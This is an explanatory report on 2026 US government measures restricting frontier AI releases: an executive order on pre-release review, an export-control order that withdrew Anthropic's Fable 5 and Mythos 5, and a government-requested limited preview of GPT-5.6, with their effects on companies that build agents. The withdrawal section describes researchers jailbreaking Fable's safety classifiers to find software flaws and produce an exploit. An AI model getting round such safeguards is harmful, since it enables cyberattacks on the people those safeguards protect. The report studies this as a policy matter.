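# Government restrictions and bans on releasing frontier AI models, and their effect on companies that build agents

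## What it means to restrict a model's release, and who builds on the model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the newest models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. Developers in the United States used to decide largely for themselves when to release a model and to whom. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, and ten days later a separate government directive led one developer to switch off two models already on sale. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go much further. These measures also affect the many other companies that sell products running on a model they do not own.

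A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so it matters a great deal who has one.

### How a model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research written for policymakers, ranks the ways of sharing a model from closed to open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next level is hosted access through an app or website, which is how people use a chatbot or the image generator Midjourney. The level after that is access through an application programming interface, or API. Another company's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's servers, and only the answer comes back. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Cloud companies resell much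 the same access, so a business that rents computing from Amazon can call several developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock service. At the more open levels, the developer releases the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A few developers also release the training code and data.

Customers who use a model through an app, an API or a cloud service never hold a copy of it. They can only send requests, which the host can refuse at any time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's danger, lists other controls the host has: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The host has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms,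 build the model into an agent and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) drew the same distinction before the current disputes. Developers of closed models can, at least in theory, cut off a malicious user, while the release of an open-weight model is irreversible. Sites that host downloads, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can still take an open-weight model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted. Open-weight models are also harder to fix, because the developer has to rely on people to install an update, whereas the host of a closed model can update it for every user at once. Closed weights can also be stolen, although there was no confirmed public case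 as of December 2025.

Published weights are harder for a government to withdraw than a hosted model, because officials would have to find every copy, including those abroad, rather than reach only the developer and perhaps a few cloud resellers.

### What an agent builder makes and what it rents

An agent is software in which a model plans and takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing code or filing an insurance claim. Many companies that sell agents rent the underlying model, called the base model, instead of training it themselves. They then add a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and checks that make a general model useful for a particular job.

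One large example is DXC Technology, which runs core computer systems for insurers and uses Claude in its Assure platform. Anthropic's *DXC brings Claude to the insurance backbone running billions of policies* describes the arrangement, though it is a marketing story and its figures are the two companies' own. When a claims document comes in, Claude identifies its type, extracts the policy, party, amount and date, and flags what a person has to do. DXC's workflow software sends the decision to the right desk. Small agents do one job each, such as taking the first report of an accident or working out how much money to set aside for a claim. A compliance layer records which person or agent made each decision and on what basis. People still make the decisions that carry legal or financial weight.

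One of these small agents calculates an injured worker's average weekly earnings before the injury, which are used to work out every later payment. DXC gave Claude the legislation, its own documented rules and its existing calculators. It says it had a working version in eight hours that was 80% right on the first pass, and claims experts handled the rest.

DXC's insurance business has 1,100 customers, including insurers, brokers and third-party administrators (firms that process claims for insurers). DXC builds the workflow, the links to insurers' records, the limits on what an agent may decide and the audit log. It rents the model that reads hundred-page files and reasons about them. The platform sends simple sorting to lighter models and saves frontier models for the long files. Losing the newest Claude would therefore hurt DXC most on its hardest work and might have little effect on the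 rest.

Avallon, a New York start-up, works on a much smaller scale. Its agents answer routine calls, read documents and enter data into an insurer's existing claims system, according to *Avallon AI*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of its investors. The profile lists a team of seven. Avallon raised $4.6 million in its seed round, according to Claims Journal's *Avallon Secures $4.6 Million Funding to Automate Insurance Claims* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a company like this is not going to train its own.

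An insurer can also build an agent itself, without an agent builder. Travelers built its own claims assistant on OpenAI's API, and OpenAI reports that the assistant expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months. This gives Travelers more control, but it has to find its own substitute if OpenAI's model becomes unavailable.

Most agents rely on models from a handful of developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine explicitly let users choose between providers. The sample leaves out single-industry products such as Avallon's, which may depend less on a few developers. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of talks by practitioners, found that industrial systems typically combine several frontier and specialised models,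 some running on local software. Staufer and colleagues warn that shared dependence creates single points of failure, citing price changes, outages and safety lapses. Government orders restricting a model are now another such risk.

### Where a government can step in

A government can act at five points in a model's life, and in the United States somebody has now used or proposed a measure at each.

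The earliest restriction comes before training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, and would ban the release of superintelligence outright, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

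Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. A rule that covers only release does not restrict internal use, even if the company's staff run the model every day. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

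The strictest measure before release is licensing, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it. A milder measure is pre-release review, in which officials or outside experts test the model, with or without the power to block its release. The US government has chosen a mild approach. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. It also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

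A government can instead allow a release and influence who gets the model. Under the same order, officials and developers together choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. Tom's Hardware wrote that this gives the government a say in which firms get early access. A government can also widen access, and another part of the order is meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Selecting users by nationality is blunter. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter directing it to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official attributed the letter to the Commerce Department. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying.

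That case overlaps with the last point at which a government can act, which is after release. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would also apply after release, by creating grounds for suing the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. Such a lawsuit would not take a model off the market, but the prospect of one increases the financial risk of releasing a model carelessly.

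None of the congressional proposals here is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could enter final legislation, and that Trump had bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

If a government stops a model before release, companies like DXC and Avallon miss an upgrade they were hoping for. A government that acts after release can draw on better evidence because people have seen the model in use, but insurers may already be processing claims with it.

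### Why act, and what could go wrong

The basic reason for restricting a model's release is that some of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer and the buyer don't have to cover the hospital's losses unless a court makes them, so they can accept a risk that the hospital would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment, and it cites a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The standard remedy in economics is to make whoever causes a harm pay for it, which is roughly what the liability bills attempt. But a company cannot pay for a harm larger than everything it owns, and the people most alarmed about AI have harms of that size in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer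 scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the pursuit of superintelligence was comparable to Russian roulette. Whether holding back a release would prevent such harms is contested.

The opposing worry is that officials will be slow or mistaken, or will use the power for political ends. A rejected May draft of the executive order allowed 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days, but the public may wait longer because it usually gets a model only after the trusted partners have had it, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Mistakes are harder to measure than delay, and secrecy makes them harder to catch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government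 directive to suspend access* (2026), the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. An official who can hold up a product can also favour friends and punish critics. Technology leaders may influence officials too. Trump reportedly put off signing the broader May version after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. If that is right, lobbying can weaken even a justified restriction.

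### Four questions to ask of any restriction

Much of the disagreement about a particular measure is over its details. Most of these concern what triggers the restriction, who decides, how long it can last, and how a developer, or a company that depends on the model, can challenge it.

Executive Order 14409 covers a model once it crosses a threshold on classified tests of its advanced cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides, in consultation with other officials, whether a model has crossed that threshold. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have it to themselves. The order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so a developer that objected would have to find another law to rely on or decline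 to take part.

TechTarget questions whether companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts can really decline. An agent builder does not have that choice, and unless it is one of the trusted partners, it has to wait until the developer releases the model more widely.

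## The June 2026 order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used export law, rather than Executive Order 14409, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law normally governs what American companies send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The public model returned within three weeks with stricter safeguards.

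### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had introduced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April, but considered it too good at hacking for general release. Instead, it gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their own software before criminals found them. On June 9, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

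Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In February the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label kept the armed forces, and contractors doing Pentagon work, from using Claude, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Glasswing caused more friction. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. It cites a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, some officials wanted the order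 before anyone had found a problem with Fable.

Within days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that the call was about something else, and that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share a report and at least five other companies also called.

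Amazon has confirmed neither version. A spokesperson said governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government overreacted. This probably made its warning more credible. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that the demand came by phone at 1 p.m. Eastern time, with no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened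 criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Fable was offline for everyone.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan.

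The Commerce Department first eased the order on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". For a few days, approved users could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than they trusted the safeguards.

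On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on July 1 through Anthropic's own app, coding tools and API. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services followed "soon after", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that gives no dates. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed restoring access for the other Glasswing partners.

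Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the technique Amazon had found, and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff and computing power to government testing, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Some of these promises resemble what the executive order asks developers to do voluntarily, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best model.

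### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks like dangerous cybersecurity work. Because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones, Anthropic set Fable's to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got past them would usually get something harmless. The company calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests within the margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

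Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that this only reached the safety margin. It gave the same tasks to other models and reports that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic was testing its own product and badly needed a good result. But Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a computer system would normally ask. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

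Administration officials said the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the workaround made a cyber weapon operable, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

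Anthropic and the government may have disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Anthropic compared what users had got out of Fable with what they could get out of rival models. The government seems to have been more worried about what else Fable could do if someone got further past its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same hole in a weaker one. Anthropic itself had said that the abilities behind Fable's safeguards were too dangerous to release. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that someone could have widened the hole. The government had not publicly spelled out its concern by June 24, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US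 over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that's accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had found inadequate on June 12. The order could still have served a purpose, because strong safeguards can have a weakness worth fixing. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

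Anthropic's broader objection was that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. The strength of this objection depends on what the standard was. A rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would stop the whole industry, but one that applied only to models at or above the level of Mythos would have stopped only Anthropic in June, and would affect other developers as their models improved.

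The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and an official's reply that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, who also disagree about whether Anthropic's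 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been hard to reach.

### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. "Technology" here means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The bureau usually makes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also send one company a private letter, called an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule.

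Lutnick's order applied inside the United States because of a doctrine called deemed export, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve Fable or Mythos to a French student in Boston, or to let a Canadian researcher on its own staff use them. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the doctrine.

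Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once, mistakes could bring criminal penalties, and the company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Blocking requests from abroad would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rests on two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the public record gives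 this worry some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But it says there is no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

A more basic question is whether providing access to a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the customer never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

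The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department could reply. The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability this way, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology itself. The essay counters that a skilled person can also laboriously work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein raised another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But the letter restricts the models as a whole and does not mention particular answers.

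Rozenshtein, writing on June 15 before he had seen the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Lawyers who commented later were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The department's position is strongest for the weights, which most clearly count as technology in the legal sense. A control limited to the weights would not have affected customers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

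The public knows the letter's wording only because reporters obtained it. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and the Harvard Law Review essay says Bloomberg published the text the next day. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because he feared foreign military intelligence would use the models. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions seem fair, since Lutnick named the danger that the regulation requires him to name but gave no facts to support it.

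Four House members, two from each party, requested more information in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard and whether it had followed the notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. They wanted a reply by June 26. The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who sponsored two of the bills described earlier.

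### What happened to companies that build on Claude

The developer blog devtake reported in *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* that software calling Fable was getting 404 ("not found") errors instead of answers. It advised developers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, two older Claude models that the order did not affect.

The damage was limited because older models were available as substitutes and Fable had been out for only a little over three days, so few companies could have rebuilt a product around it. A builder still running on Opus 4.8 lost only access to an upgrade. The order was most likely to disrupt builders whose software automatically adopts the newest model, a setup that Greenberg Traurig singled out. They could have moved to Fable without anyone deciding to, and then found on Friday night that their product had stopped working.

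The best-documented case is that of Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, the kind of user the order was meant to exclude. Legion sued the government on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the model was integral to building and running its platform.

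Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anyone seeking an emergency injunction has to argue that the harm is irreparable, so this description calls for some caution. Legion had used Fable for a few days at most, and its Canadian developers could still use Opus 4.8. It also argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension, but only competitors using other developers' models could have gained on it, because those that relied on Claude had lost Fable too. The complaint is better evidence that an order can hurt builders it wasn't aimed at than of how much Legion lost.

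Users abroad would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The order was meant to protect security, but it interrupted an ally's safety testing.

Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies shows how difficult it would be to comply while keeping a model available to Americans. An employee may use Claude without logging in to it, through a sales tool or coding environment that passes on their request in the background, or an agent may send the request with nobody watching. Anthropic would see the account of the tool's or agent's builder, but would not know who was using it. The firm therefore told companies to trace every direct and indirect connection to the restricted models, and to find out whether foreign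 employees, contractors or affiliates could reach them. It also suggested checking model aliases and automatic routing, in case a test system or a supplier was still sending requests to Fable.

The firm warned that rerouting to another model could break a company's promise to a customer to use a particular model, and that a regulator might expect the company to test the replacement first. The company should also record when it cut off access and what it used instead. Smaller agent builders usually don't have a compliance department to do this over a weekend.

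The press and law-firm accounts from June and July contain no figures for lost revenue, failed tasks or customers who left. Most builders may have lost very little from the shutdown, or the losses may have been spread across many companies that had no reason to publish them.

Fable was also a somewhat different product when it came back. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A coding agent running on Fable could therefore have a step in the middle of a job handled by Opus. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. These are users' impressions, and nobody seems to have compared the two versions systematically. Anthropic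 said it would work to reduce false alarms.

### What kind of precedent it set

The shutdown came roughly a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. There is a good case for letting the government act this fast, because if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, criminals could have used it while the government deliberated. But lifting the order took 18 days, and during that time nobody outside the talks could tell what Anthropic had to do. The power to issue such an order this quickly would be easier to defend if the order were also reviewed as quickly.

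Without stated reasons, other developers could not tell from the letter which abilities or which kind of jailbreak would get their own models withdrawn. The lack of reasons also made suspicion of political motives hard to settle. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks wrote that anyone connecting the order to that dispute was wrong, according to Tom's Hardware. The official explanation, that only Mythos-class models were dangerous enough, is plausible, and the department could have supported it by publishing even a summary of how it had compared Fable with other models.

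As for an appeal, Lutnick's letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the House members had to ask what criteria the department would use to rescind the order and who would decide. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It was worth close to a trillion dollars and could send senior engineers to Washington within two days, which a smaller developer might have struggled to do. Its customers took no part in those talks. Legion went to court, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left no order for a judge to suspend. Remote use of a model may well not be an export, but this made no difference to the outcome.

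The order is a weak legal precedent but a strong practical one. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to cross the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

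Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to do so when outside testing shows a model to be unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Export law could provide some of these protections. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features it is concerned about and publish them as a formal control, so that every developer would know in advance what is restricted.

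## The White House review of models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, is much less restrictive than the letter. It lets developers show the government their most capable models before release, but gives no official the power to block a release. Before the end of the month, however, OpenAI had held back a finished model at the government's request. The White House insists that the review is voluntary, while critics say it amounts to licensing.

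### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The test measures only how good a model is at hacking. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" once the director of the National Security Agency decides that it has crossed the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on it, but it also means they can't work out for themselves whether their next model will be covered. They can ask officials while the model is in development, and the officials can share their results "as appropriate".

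Every step of the framework is optional. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners to get the model next, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no further condition on releasing the model to everyone else.

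The order includes no instructions for officials who find something alarming during those 30 days, and it gives them no power to delay the release. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the scheme they were considering to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. Both the May draft and the signed order include a disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which appears at the end of Section 3 in the signed order.

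The government was already testing new models before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The order added a secret threshold, gave the security agencies a larger role, and gave the government a say in who gets a model first.

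### Early access as the companies ran it

Developers had already been releasing some models to selected organisations first, a practice known as staged access. The aim is to give defenders time to fix their software before criminals can use the same model to attack it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a narrow version of this, because Anthropic picked the organisations that could use Mythos. OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Its broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives developers more help with security work once OpenAI has verified their identity. According to Neowin, OpenAI was widening access to its security-focused model to thousands of developers while Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies. OpenAI was stricter with a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered in a limited preview to people defending critical infrastructure.

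A narrow scheme is easier to police but leaves out most of the people who have software to protect. Broadening it helps more defenders but makes it rely more heavily on identity checks and the model's safeguards.

The government had some influence even then, since it reportedly approved Anthropic's original list of Glasswing organisations. But Anthropic itself had decided not to sell Mythos to the public. In June, officials asked for the same treatment for a model that OpenAI was about to release to everyone.

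### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The day before the news broke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

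OpenAI complied with the request but objected publicly. Altman wrote on social media that it was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. The company said it was accepting the limit as the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the administration on the framework the executive order had called for.

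In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave a reason of its own for going slowly. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the series, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and that this was partly why it was adding stronger safeguards and releasing the model in phases. Altman's post makes it fairly clear that the government caused the delay. OpenAI may still have found the extra time useful, since it said the preview would help it learn whether its new filters were blocking legitimate work.

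OpenAI described the early users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Company executives told WIRED (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*) that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but couldn't explain exactly how the White House was approving them. The Information had reported that officials would approve customers one by one, according to Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch*. Bloomberg reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to The Stack. Others used OpenAI's own API or its coding agent, Codex.

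OpenAI limited access to the whole series, so agent builders that weren't on the list had to wait for the cheaper models as well as for Sol. One of these was Terra, a mid-range model that OpenAI said performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Although GPT-5.5 was already on sale, Terra may have been held back because its hacking ability also improved strongly when OpenAI let it reason for longer. It is unclear whether officials asked for a limit on all three models or OpenAI preferred to launch them together.

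The preview lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the series to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Altman told CNBC that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). This makes it hard to judge whether the delay was worth it. Thirteen days was a reasonable wait if officials found a serious hole in the safeguards and OpenAI closed it, but many customers waited for very little if the changes were minor. Altman said he thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The review was fairly quick,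 but OpenAI's executives couldn't explain part of it.

The preview also went beyond the procedure in the executive order. The framework didn't exist yet, and the order describes early access for trusted partners but doesn't call for developers to delay wider release until officials are satisfied.

### The White House's denial

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI said that it had received one from government leaders. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

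The denial accurately describes the executive order, but it doesn't fit well with the reported details, since Lutnick wanted to know that the government had approved the model and officials were commenting on a list of customers. Perhaps the White House means that OpenAI could legally have ignored all of this, which may well be true, but OpenAI evidently didn't want to.

The White House repeated the denial a week later, when CNBC reported that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries the July 17 report, attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

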